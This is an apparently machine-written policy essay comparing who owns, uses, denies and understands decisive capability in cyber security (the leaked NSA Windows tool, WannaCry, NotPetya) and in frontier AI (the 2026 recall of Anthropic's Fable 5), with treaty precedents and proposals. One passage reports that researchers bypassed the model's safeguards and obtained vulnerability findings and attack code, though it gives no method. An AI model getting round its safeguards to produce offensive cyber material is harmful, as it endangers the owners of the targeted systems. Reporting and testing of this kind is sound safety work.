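# Private companies and states as holders of decisive capability in cyber security and frontier AI

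## Who controls what in cyber security and in frontier AI

Governments and private companies divide power differently in cyber security and in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). In cyber security, governments have held the strongest means of attack, while companies own most of the networks and software under attack. In frontier AI, a few private companies build and hold the strongest systems, and governments depend on those companies for access. Both descriptions are rough and disputed. Either way, diplomats have an awkward problem, because states traditionally make international rules for one another, but companies own much of what these rules would govern.

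### Decisive capability and its four parts

A capability is decisive if its holder can use it to bring about an outcome that others cannot prevent or match. The strongest cyberattack tools and the strongest AI models may qualify. A tool is not decisive if every rival also has it, or if a target can defeat it by installing a free update. A capability can therefore stop being decisive overnight, even if the capability itself has not changed.

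A company or state can "have" such a capability in at least four senses. It can own the system as property. It can be able to use the system for its own ends, with the staff, hardware and permission that requires. It can be able to deny the system to others by withholding it, switching it off or repairing the weakness it depends on. And it can understand what the system does, and why, well enough to foresee its effects. Each of these can lie with a different party. For example, a leasing firm can own a passenger jet while an airline flies it, a regulator has the power to ground it, and the manufacturer's engineers know best how it fails.

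### The Windows flaw, WannaCry and NotPetya

Before spring 2017, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, learned of a vulnerability in Microsoft Windows. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and it is called a zero-day while the software's maker does not know about it. The NSA kept the flaw secret and, as Fortune (2017) reported, used it to build a hacking tool for its own use.

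During that secret period, Microsoft owned Windows and could have rewritten any line of it. The NSA had built the tool, could use it and understood the flaw. It could not be sure that it alone had this capability, because others could find the same flaw or steal the tool, and thieves did take a copy. Microsoft had the power to deny the capability, because it could have fixed the flaw for every customer if it had known about it. The NSA's capability therefore depended on Microsoft not knowing about the flaw.

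Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. In April a group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool online, according to MS-ISAC's *Cyber Alert* (2017), a warning from the body that shares threat information among US state and local governments. Because the patch was already available, the tool was no longer decisive against machines that had installed it. Unpatched machines were in more danger than before, because anybody could now use the tool and the NSA had no way to withdraw it. The power to deny its use had moved to Microsoft, and then to whoever maintained each computer, since a patch does nothing until someone installs it.

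Many people had not. On 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware (software that locks a computer and demands payment) used the leaked tool to hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, the U.S. Department of Justice later blamed a North Korean hacking team.

England's public hospitals are the best-documented victims, thanks to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run the hospitals and locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. Health officials estimated that the trusts cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and hospitals in five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, so the March patch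 would have protected them. NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, had sent out critical alerts in March and April. It had also inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it had no authority to make a trust fix anything. The trusts held the power of denial over their own machines and had not used it. A cyber-security researcher stopped WannaCry that same evening by finding and activating a kill-switch.

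NotPetya followed on 27 June. It used the same leaked tool but also harvested passwords from the machines it reached, so it could hit firms that had installed the patch, according to *Petya/NotPetya* by ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors. Microsoft's power to deny was therefore limited even when customers applied its fix. The White House attributed the attack to the Russian military and put the damage in the billions of dollars. Ukraine, the target, took 80% of the damage, according to an estimate by the security firm ESET cited in Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Bystanders suffered the rest, including the shipping company Maersk, which lost $300 million. In Pennsylvania, the Heritage Valley hospital network lost its most critical computer systems for about a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian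 GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware*. Together, the hospital network, a FedEx subsidiary and a drug manufacturer lost nearly $1 billion.

Two states hostile to the United States had thus used an American tool against targets that included American companies. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, a blog post from the weekend of WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The leak was worse than such a theft in that stolen files can be copied without limit, but a software manufacturer can send out an update to protect its customers, whereas no manufacturer can disarm a stolen missile that way. The post is less one-sided than the missile comparison suggests, since Smith also conceded that Microsoft had "the first responsibility" to address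 such attacks and that customers who never update cannot protect themselves.

### A frontier AI model, from chips to recall

Claude Fable 5, which the AI lab Anthropic released in June 2026, makes a useful partner for the Windows case because its maker and the US government fought over it in public. (An AI lab is a company that trains frontier AI models.)

Training a frontier AI model takes a great deal of specialised hardware, and the US Commerce Department has used export controls on that hardware to preserve an American lead. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, found that effective governance has mostly focused on physical things. These are easier to control than ideas or files because customs officers can hold them at a port. A government can therefore deny others much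 of the hardware they need to train a model without owning any of it.

Training uses the hardware to produce model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights can run the model, and a lab that keeps them on its own computers fully owns it. Governments were more central to earlier technologies. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, notes that the internet grew out of ARPANET, a US Defense Department project, and that federal agencies defined its protocols. The many private firms that arrived in the 1990s built on this public foundation. Because the foundation of today's AI is private, the state has lost its view of where the technology is heading. Kim adds that the labs do not fully understand their own systems either, and work by making a model larger, observing what it can do and adjusting. By contrast, some engineers at the NSA,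 and later at Microsoft, understood the Windows flaw very well.

Governments get a partial look at frontier models during testing. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside firms and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). No statute required Anthropic to give officials this access. The White House has since made testing more formal, though it is still voluntary. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a framework was ready, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the administration had still not published it. It is also unclear who the testers answer to. Staff at the Commerce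 Department's nominally independent AI safety centre have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

On 9 June, Anthropic sold the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that passed risky requests on cyber security and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 came without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic described its cyber security capabilities as the strongest of any model in the world. The company set one price for both and, in consultation with the US government, chose a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers who could have Mythos 5. A private firm was in effect deciding who could hold something close to a first-rate offensive cyber capability, meaning the tools, knowledge and people needed to break into or damage other parties' computer systems.

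Three days later, on 12 June, the government took part of that decision away from Anthropic. It sent the company a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the letter came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off for all customers. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

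The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that a new filter now blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had an interest in making these claims, since its product had been off the market. Axios, in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), noted that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. Anthropic also acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass is. This weakens the company's position as much as the government's, because neither had a standard for measuring the danger they were arguing over.

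| | The Windows tool, 2017 | Claude Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned it? | Microsoft owned the flawed software. The NSA owned the tool, until others had copies. | Anthropic, throughout. |
| Who could use it? | The NSA and anyone else who had obtained a copy, then anyone who downloaded it. | Anthropic and its customers, but no customer from 12 to 30 June. |
| Who could deny it to others? | The NSA, only while nobody else had a copy. From March 2017 Microsoft and each computer's owner, through the patch. | Anthropic, through safeguards and access lists. The US government, by order. |
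| Who understood it? | The NSA and perhaps others, then Microsoft, then specialists everywhere. | Nobody fully. Anthropic knew most, and outside testers knew part. |

The row on denial is surprising because the US government could not recall a tool it had built itself in 2017, yet in 2026 it sent a letter and recalled a private company's tool in about a day. The difference is partly legal and partly technical. Fable 5's customers never had the weights. They sent requests to computers running the model, and those computers could stop responding. If the weights had been on the open internet, the Commerce Department's letter could not have recalled them, just as a letter to the Shadow Brokers could not have recalled the 2017 tool. Some models already cannot be recalled for this reason. Axios noted in the same report that Chinese developers were already releasing open-weight models, which anyone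 may download, that rivalled the previous tier of Anthropic's products.

Control also depends to a surprising degree on which government is involved. Britain's testers had helped probe Fable 5 before its launch, but the order, as written, shut them out along with every other foreigner. Washington could give orders to the company that owned the model, while everyone else could be cut off by either a foreign company or a foreign state.

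### Four views and three disputed questions

States have been negotiating international rules on cyber security for more than twenty years. At the United Nations, they worked through Groups of Governmental Experts (a few states) and then Open-Ended Working Groups (all states), and agreed on eleven voluntary norms of state behaviour. The last working group finished in July 2025, and a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, took over and first met in March 2026. Microsoft called in February 2017 for a Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty that would, among other things, make governments report vulnerabilities to software makers. In 2018, technology companies made a pledge about their own conduct, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. Later that year, France launched the Paris Call, a set of principles that states, companies and civil society groups can sign.

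These efforts, and the newer argument over AI, reflect four views of who should make the rules. Some people think states alone should, because only states can bind themselves under international law and, as RUSI's *UN Norms* (from a London defence think tank) points out, states with advanced cyber capabilities are unwilling to discuss them with outsiders. Others would have companies write the rules, since they own the systems, repair them and are often the first to respond to an attack. The multistakeholder view would include companies, technical bodies and civil society alongside governments. Finally, some writers on AI think the labs have become too powerful for any of these arrangements, and that states should deal with them roughly as they deal with one another.

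Some of the disagreement is about legitimacy, which evidence cannot settle, but much of it depends on three questions that evidence can help answer. The first is who holds decisive capability, because rules that leave out its holders will not restrain them. The second is whether governments can command the AI companies on their territory. The June order shows that Washington can stop a lab from selling a model. This is a much weaker power than directing what the lab builds, but a company that must obey such orders is hard to regard as a sovereign. The third is whether companies keep their promises when no public body enforces them. After the recall, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. These commitments are voluntary, as is nearly everything that companies have offered in either field.

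## The case for leaving the rules to states

People who would leave international rules to states start from the weakness of voluntary commitments. A company can drop one whenever it likes, and its next chief executive may never have agreed with it. A government can pass a law that binds every company on its territory, including those that would never have volunteered. It can also send in inspectors and punish people who lie to them. No company can do any of this to a competitor. Anthropic could promise Washington earlier access to its own models, but not to OpenAI's.

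On this view, private ownership changes how governments carry out a rule and has no bearing on who should agree to it. Private firms own most of the world's merchant ships, yet states negotiate the treaties on shipping and then pass laws that shipowners must obey. Diplomats can ask shipowners for advice. They do not give them a vote, partly because a company's directors answer to its shareholders, whereas a government answers to its citizens. (This part of the argument is weaker for governments that their citizens cannot vote out.)

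### The United Nations talks on cyber security

The main precedent in cyber security is a long series of negotiations at the United Nations, which Russia began in 1998 by proposing a binding agreement. James Lewis, who was rapporteur to three of the later expert groups, writes for RUSI that Russia wanted to hold back the United States in a military technology where Russia was far behind. After the proposal failed, Russia suggested a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The first GGE, in 2004, reached no agreement because of American opposition.

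In 2015, a United Nations Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) with 20 members agreed on eleven voluntary norms in its report (United Nations, 2015). Some observers called the agreement a diplomatic victory, according to Just Security's *International Law and the UN GGE Report on Information Security*. The General Assembly then called by consensus on all member states to use the report as a guide. The last GGE, with experts from 25 states, wrote guidance on each norm in 2021. Two Open-Ended Working Groups (OEWGs) continued the discussion from 2019 to 2025.

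In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), the grammatical subject of all eleven norms is "States" or "A State", even in the three that most concern private conduct.

One norm is that a state should not knowingly let anyone use computers or networks on its territory to commit acts that violate international law. According to the experts' guidance, a government that learns of such an act should take reasonable steps to end it, whether another state or a private group is responsible. It need not monitor everything on its networks. If it lacks the skill to act, it can ask another state or a private company for help.

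Under the norm on supply chains, states should do what they reasonably can to keep technology products secure from manufacture to delivery, so that people can trust what they buy. The experts suggested that governments could require manufacturers to build in security and maintain it for the life of a product, and could ban hidden functions such as backdoors. Such a law would certainly affect a company like Microsoft, but the norm would apply to the company only through legislation.

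Under the norm on vulnerabilities, states should "encourage responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities" and share what they know about remedies. The experts' suggestions include legal protection for researchers who look for flaws and curbs on the trade in vulnerabilities. The norm does not require a government to report a flaw that its intelligence agencies have found. The United States had accepted the norm well before the NSA's Windows tool leaked in 2017, and could argue that it did not violate the norm by keeping secret the flaw the tool exploited.

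All of this is voluntary, although UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, observes that diplomats still mix voluntary expectations with mandatory rules when they discuss state behaviour. The second OEWG's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (United Nations, 2025), which states adopted by consensus on 11 July 2025, reaffirmed the eleven norms and added none. In it, states noted that large language models had made malicious activity easier, proposed safeguards on commercial hacking tools, and wanted manufacturers to put security ahead of releasing products quickly. They also created the Global Mechanism, where companies may take part only in a "strictly consultative" role, on terms that remain in dispute.

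The Global Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with annual meetings for four years and a review conference in the fifth. It decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. It held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, delegates agreed on agendas for 2026 and 2027 but argued over how to appoint people to run its two thematic groups. States also remained divided between those that want to carry out the existing norms and those that want new binding ones. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary of the session, records that several delegations described AI as a force multiplier for attackers. Some participants did not want to duplicate the UN's separate talks on governing AI. The Global Mechanism's chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador,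 also co-chairs those talks, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva that same month. The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December.

After 28 years, states have eleven voluntary norms and a permanent forum to discuss them. This is a modest result, but every UN member has accepted the norms, including governments that agree on little else.

### How states answer for what companies do

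A norm that mentions only states can still affect companies if international law holds states responsible for what companies do. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, from the cabinet down to a local police officer, but not normally for the conduct of private persons or companies. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally regard them as a statement of customary law.

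One exception is that a state answers for a company when the state's law gives the company governmental powers and the company is using them. In the Commission's example of a railway with police powers, the state is responsible for how the railway uses those powers but not for how it sells tickets. A state also answers for a company that acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

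Anthropic's decision to train and sell Claude Fable 5 was commercial, like selling tickets, so the United States would not ordinarily be responsible for it. The United States would be responsible for the order of 12 June 2026 if it broke an obligation to another country, because the Commerce Department, which issued it, is an organ of the state. The order told Anthropic to bar only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everybody. Lawyers could argue about whether the state or the company was responsible for American customers losing access.

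A state can also be responsible for failing to act. If a crowd seizes an embassy, the host country is responsible if it failed to protect or recover the building, though not for the seizure itself. The classic case is Corfu Channel, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949 after two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had given no warning. Lawyers trace the modern duty of due diligence to this case. The duty requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop its territory being used to harm other states. The UN norm on territory closely follows the court's wording.

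Due diligence is a duty to make an effort, so a state can meet it even if harm follows. The duty also depends on what the state knew. American officials helped test Fable 5 before its launch, so the United States would struggle to claim ignorance of anything they found. A government that never inspected a lab could claim ignorance more easily, unless a court decided that it should have inspected. The duty could therefore discourage the kind of inspection an AI treaty would need.

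States also disagree on how far the duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In the 2021 United Nations report, the experts wrote that states "must not" use proxies to commit wrongful acts, but only that they "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors do not use their territory for such acts. The 2025 United Nations report still listed due diligence as a topic for further discussion.

Space law is much stricter. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to reserve outer space for states, while the United States wanted room for private companies. They compromised on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (United Nations, 2002), which makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. It also requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for a company's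 activities. According to a commentary from the International Institute of Space Law, a state is responsible for a private operator's wrongful act whatever that state's own space law provides. A separate article makes the launching state liable for damage.

If states adopted the same rule for AI, the United States would answer for a lab's breach of a treaty as though a federal department had committed it. This would give Washington a strong reason to supervise the labs, and other governments would know whom to hold responsible. However, the rule would be harder to apply to AI because the Outer Space Treaty does not define "the appropriate State". A rocket's launch site and registry help narrow it down, but a lab can have its headquarters in one country, its data centres in another and its customers everywhere. There was also hardly any private space industry to object in 1967, whereas an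 AI treaty would affect companies that already exist and have plenty of money to spend on lobbying.

### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel because it covers an industry that was already large and mostly private. The industry's products can also have both civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Banning every such chemical would have been absurd, so the negotiators gave inspectors access to the factories.

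A company declares what it makes to an authority in its own country. The authority passes the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which can send inspectors. The rules cover many chemicals besides known weapon ingredients. A plant must generally declare itself if, in the previous year, it produced more than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals that are not on the convention's lists. For a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements that occur in many chemical weapons, the threshold is 30 tonnes.

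More than 80 states have chemical plants that inspectors may visit, according to Diplomat Magazine, and for years the OPCW inspected 241 industrial sites annually. The number fell during the pandemic, and the OPCW planned 200 inspections for each of 2024 and 2025. That is two or three per country a year on average, so the system depends on honest declarations by companies and on the chance of an inspection.

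In Britain, the companies' duties come from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes how a unit inside the department handles declarations, inspections and licences. The minister must report to Parliament on the Act every year. British chemical companies admit inspectors because of the convention, although no chemical company signed it.

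The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that states can make rules for private industry without giving it a formal role in making them, but chemical firms had much less to lose than AI labs would. Most of them did not sell weapons, and inspections helped them prove it. The convention required them to do paperwork and give up some privacy. A treaty limiting the most capable AI models would restrict the main thing the leading labs are trying to make.

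### From a treaty to one lab

Suppose the United States, China and a few dozen other states sign a treaty. Each promises that nobody on its territory will train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations without a licence. Each also promises that nobody will give outsiders access to such a model until tests show that it cannot break into a well-defended network unaided.

An official who can count a lab's chips and the days they run can estimate whether it has crossed the line of 10²⁶ operations, much as a chemical inspector can compare a plant's tonnage with its declaration. For example, a data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ per second in total and reaches 10²⁶ after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The agreement could still fail before it was applied to any lab, if China or the United States refused to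 sign or later withdrew.

Next, each state has to turn its promise into national law. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate would have to approve the treaty, and Congress would probably have to pass a statute that made unlicensed training a crime and let an agency inspect data centres. Congress could refuse, or it could define "training" so narrowly that a lab could do most of the work in later rounds of refinement that did not count. The International Law Commission says that a state cannot use its internal law as an excuse for breaking an international obligation, and that a federal government answers for its constituent states too. But this responsibility does not guarantee that domestic authorities will comply. In 1999 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German national, while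 it considered his case. Arizona executed him even though the court had said that the state's governor had to act in line with the country's international undertakings.

If Congress passed the statute, the agency would issue licences. A licence might allow one lab to do one training run at a named data centre, provided it logged chip use, secured the model weights and gave government testers access before release. The weak point is the agency's knowledge. If it has too few engineers to check the logs, it must trust the lab's records. It also needs a test that both sides accept, which Anthropic and the government lacked in their dispute over Fable 5. An agency might also be more lenient with a lab it regarded as a national asset.

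The lab now has a specific legal duty to keep its new model from customers until the model passes. It could evade the duty by hiding a training run, splitting the work with another company or moving to a country outside the treaty. Even if it obeyed every condition, a thief could steal the weights. The state could prosecute the thief if it found them, but it could not recall the copies.

Other countries also have to be able to see all these steps. China would want to know that the American agency was enforcing its licences, and the United States would want to know the same about China's. In the chemical case, international inspectors visit the plants. Nobody has yet built an equivalent for AI, and whether Washington or Beijing would use its powers against its own labs is a separate question.

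### A handful of countries, two of them rivals

Supporters of a treaty can reply that AI is an easier case than cyber security because so few countries have to agree. Lewis estimates for RUSI that perhaps fifty countries have offensive cyber capabilities. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) finds that everything needed to develop frontier models, from energy and chips to talent and capital, lies with a handful of actors in the United States, China and Europe. Frontier training also needs enormous data centres that take time to build, whereas attackers can write hacking tools in any office. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

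Small groups of states have also controlled dangerous technology with little formal structure. Lewis gives the example of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement whose members rely on shared intelligence to check compliance. He records very few breaches and credits this to the members' common view of the danger.

The United States and China do not share a view of AI, and a treaty that either rejected would be nearly worthless. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. The leader may think any limit would help its rival, while the rival may see a limit as an attempt to preserve that lead. A treaty is easier to negotiate because so few countries are involved, but a single refusal could also make it fail, whereas a negotiation among fifty states could survive one.

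Concentration may not last, either. Stauffacher warns that capable models are spreading to smaller devices, where inspectors could not track them by counting chips in data centres. He also cites a UN finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major initiatives on AI governance. These countries have little reason to help enforce a bargain that a few rich producers struck among themselves.

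### Proposals for a narrow agreement

Stauffacher's proposal, published in July 2026 by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, would limit the binding part of any agreement to loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Technical cooperation on matters such as testing methods and incident reports would remain voluntary, and each state would decide everything else for itself. That same month, the foundation and three other organisations, none of them a government, launched a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks to address the same dangers.

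The binding rules would apply only to models that were trained with at least a threshold amount of computing, set somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, and that had shown abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. This threshold is ten to a hundred times the figure at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Stauffacher accepts that a fixed number becomes a poorer guide as developers learn to do more with less computing, so he would have a UN scientific panel review it regularly. A model trained with less computing than the threshold would still escape the rules, even if it could do the same harm.

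His precedent is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on extra capital and closer supervision for the banks whose collapse could bring down the global system, and left the rest of finance to national regulators. The comparison explains the narrow scope well, but it is an odd model for a binding treaty, because the international standards for those banks have no legal force until national authorities adopt them.

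Stauffacher thinks access to the technology will decide whether most countries accept these proposals. He would pair the limits with shared regional computing facilities and public funding for open models, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty paired its restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. Many countries in the Global South think the nuclear powers never properly kept that promise, so he wants the help to be funded and to come early. But the open models would have to stay below the threshold, since no state could enforce conditions on weights that anyone can download.

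Finke concentrates on how an agreement to limit AI should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train a model. Such a cap would slow AI progress without stopping it, because better data and algorithms would still bring improvements. Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly dealt with members that wanted to leave early.

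Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out what conditions must be met before development can safely speed up again. A state could leave sooner in extraordinary circumstances, after four months' notice. The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre, so that if a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to catch up, the members could respond before it finished building.

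This is a sensible way to reassure a nervous signatory, but it also shows how little would hold the agreement together. Finke assumes that members could not shut down one another's computing, so the main penalty for cheating would be a damaged reputation. Finke also assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they fear it less, the pressure to leave would be strong from the start. Companies would add to that pressure, since Finke expects firms with money at stake to work hard to meet the formal conditions for lifting the cap, whether or not the danger had passed.

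### Why states broke the cyber norms

The only penalty for breaking the eleven UN cyber norms is embarrassment, which has done little to restrain states. *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* (Devanny, 2025) calls the norms "perfunctory, self-evident truths" and argues that states routinely flout the three that prohibit something: allowing malicious activity from their territory, attacking another country's critical infrastructure, and attacking its computer emergency response teams. Cybercrime has grown since 2015, and states increasingly plant malware in one another's infrastructure for later use. NotPetya, which the White House blamed on the Russian military, struck two years after Russia had accepted the norms.

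Lewis says just as bluntly in the RUSI commentary that the cause is every major power's unwillingness to give up offensive cyber operations. The negotiators were able to agree because they avoided most of the likely disputes by keeping espionage off the agenda and discussing attacks only in general terms. They also did not agree on any means of verification.

It is unclear how much of this would apply to frontier AI. In cyber security, governments were negotiating limits on their own weapons. Devanny quotes the security researcher Dave Aitel's remark that "every government disagrees internally": while diplomats draft norms, military and intelligence services defend their freedom to act or carry on as before. An AI treaty would mainly limit what private labs build, and governments routinely limit other people's products. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits the idea that governments accept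 limits on companies more readily than on themselves fairly well. Private companies have accepted inspections for decades, while one of the worst violations came from a government. OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons after Syria joined the convention.

But the norm on territory does not fit. Much of the activity it should stop is ordinary crime, and intelligence services don't lose a weapon when police arrest a ransomware gang. States have failed to uphold this norm too, sometimes because they lack the skill and sometimes because the gangs are useful to them. At the July 2026 session, according to UNIDIR, states complained that the distinctions between state operations, criminal groups and hacktivists were becoming less clear.

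Money can be as strong a motive as security for a government to leave private actors unrestrained. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to hack for trade secrets to help their own companies. Lewis writes that the deal collapsed within months, as private and state entities in China returned to commercial espionage. Beijing was either unable or unwilling to control the private entities. The leading AI labs are worth far more to their home countries than those entities were to China, so a government might well be reluctant to restrain the labs even if it had no military use for their models.

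Governments have military uses for frontier AI models. The US government already restricts chip exports to preserve an American lead, and Anthropic consulted it about who should have Mythos 5. Once a state's hackers and defenders rely on a lab's models, its negotiators will have the same reason to protect those models that American negotiators had to protect the NSA's tools. If that is right, states have a better chance of agreeing on limits now than after their armed forces depend on the technology.

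Private ownership can give a government another reason to refuse inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no equivalent of the OPCW. It objected that inspections would endanger national security and American companies' confidential business information.

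## The case for companies writing rules: the Digital Geneva Convention and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord

On 14 February 2017, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a security conference in San Francisco that states should adopt a Digital Geneva Convention and promise not to attack civilians online in peacetime. Only states could sign such a treaty, but Smith proposed what it should contain. He wanted technology companies to agree on rules for themselves at the same time.

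### Smith's bargain

Smith's argument in Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) starts from the point that states attack one another online through submarine cables, data centres, laptops and phones that are civilians' private property. Private companies also run and secure these systems, so their employees are usually the first to respond when a state attacks.

In 2016, Microsoft staff noticed that a state-linked hacking group had registered internet domains whose names included Microsoft's trademarks. Microsoft went to a US federal court, which appointed a special master to supervise the case. Whenever the group registered another fake Microsoft domain, Microsoft could have the registry transfer it to a server under Microsoft's control in less than 24 hours, which stopped the flow of data from infected computers to the hackers. By the time of the speech, Microsoft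 had taken down 60 domains in 49 countries.

Technology companies have a better claim to be heard than shipowners have, because navies protect merchant ships, whereas Microsoft was spending $1 billion a year on security and doing much of the protecting itself. It is less clear that this work also entitles a company to draft the rules. Smith compared technology companies to the Red Cross, which helps to protect civilians under the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949. The comparison gives some support to company drafting, because the International Committee of the Red Cross is a private body and prepared drafts of the 1949 conventions for governments to negotiate. But unlike technology companies, the Red Cross doesn't sell products to the governments that the rules would bind.

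Smith offered governments neutrality in return for restraint. Technology companies would become a "Digital Switzerland" that protected customers everywhere and helped nobody attack them, a policy he summed up as "100 percent defense and zero percent offense". They would give security patches to all users, regardless of who was attacking them or why. Smith reasoned that every government needs computer systems it can trust, whatever its politics. Microsoft also had a commercial reason for neutrality, since a foreign ministry that suspects that Windows helps American spies may buy a different operating system.

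### What the convention would have required

Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez, political scientists who studied the campaign for a chapter of *Governing Cyberspace* (Broeders and van den Berg, 2020), list six commitments that Smith asked of states:

1. Do not target technology companies, the rest of the private sector or critical infrastructure.
2. Help companies to detect, contain, respond to and recover from attacks.
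3. Report vulnerabilities to the software's maker instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them.
4. Show restraint in developing cyberweapons.
5. Work to stop cyberweapons from spreading.
6. Limit offensive operations so that they do not cause mass damage.

The third commitment is the most demanding. Four weeks after the speech, Microsoft patched the Windows flaw that the NSA had been exploiting in secret. Under the convention, the NSA would have had to report the flaw when it found it, leaving no tool for the Shadow Brokers to leak or WannaCry to use. The UN norm on vulnerabilities, by contrast, is only that states should encourage responsible reporting.

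The fourth and sixth commitments assume that states will go on building and using cyberweapons, so Smith was not asking them to disarm completely. States would also have had plenty of ways to attack without using secret flaws. Smith cited an estimate that 90% of hacking begins with a phishing email, which tricks a person into giving the attacker access.

In April 2017 Microsoft published three short policy papers, on the convention, an accord among companies and an organisation to attribute attacks. *Policy Paper Industry Accord* repeats the claim that technology companies are the "first responders for cyberspace" and accuses governments of endangering public trust by sponsoring attacks. Microsoft was also asking more of states. Eggenschwiler (2020) records in *Non-State Actors and Norms of Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace* that the company now wanted them to stay out of the accounts of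 journalists and of citizens involved in elections, and not to put backdoors in mass-market products.

The attribution organisation was meant to deter states from breaking the rules. Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would examine an attack and publish the evidence that a particular state was behind it. Smith compared this to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites and measure what is there, whereas Smith's experts would have started work after an attack. They could perhaps have shown who launched NotPetya, but they could not have discovered that the NSA knew of a flaw and had not reported it. The commitment to report flaws, which was the most demanding, would therefore have been the hardest to check.

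In 2019 Microsoft, the Hewlett Foundation and Mastercard helped found the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva, which assists victims and analyses attacks. Eggenschwiler regards the institute as the realisation of Smith's idea. It realises the idea only in part, because it is a charity rather than an organisation that governments have agreed to join.

Eggenschwiler cites two lawyers who had a different objection. They called the proposal "both legally confusing and politically unrealistic", since the Fourth Geneva Convention applies in armed conflict and states already have legal obligations to one another in peacetime. The point about armed conflict is mostly an objection to the name. Smith knew that the 1949 convention covers wartime, and he was complaining that states were now attacking civilians in peacetime.

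### A treaty without a sponsor

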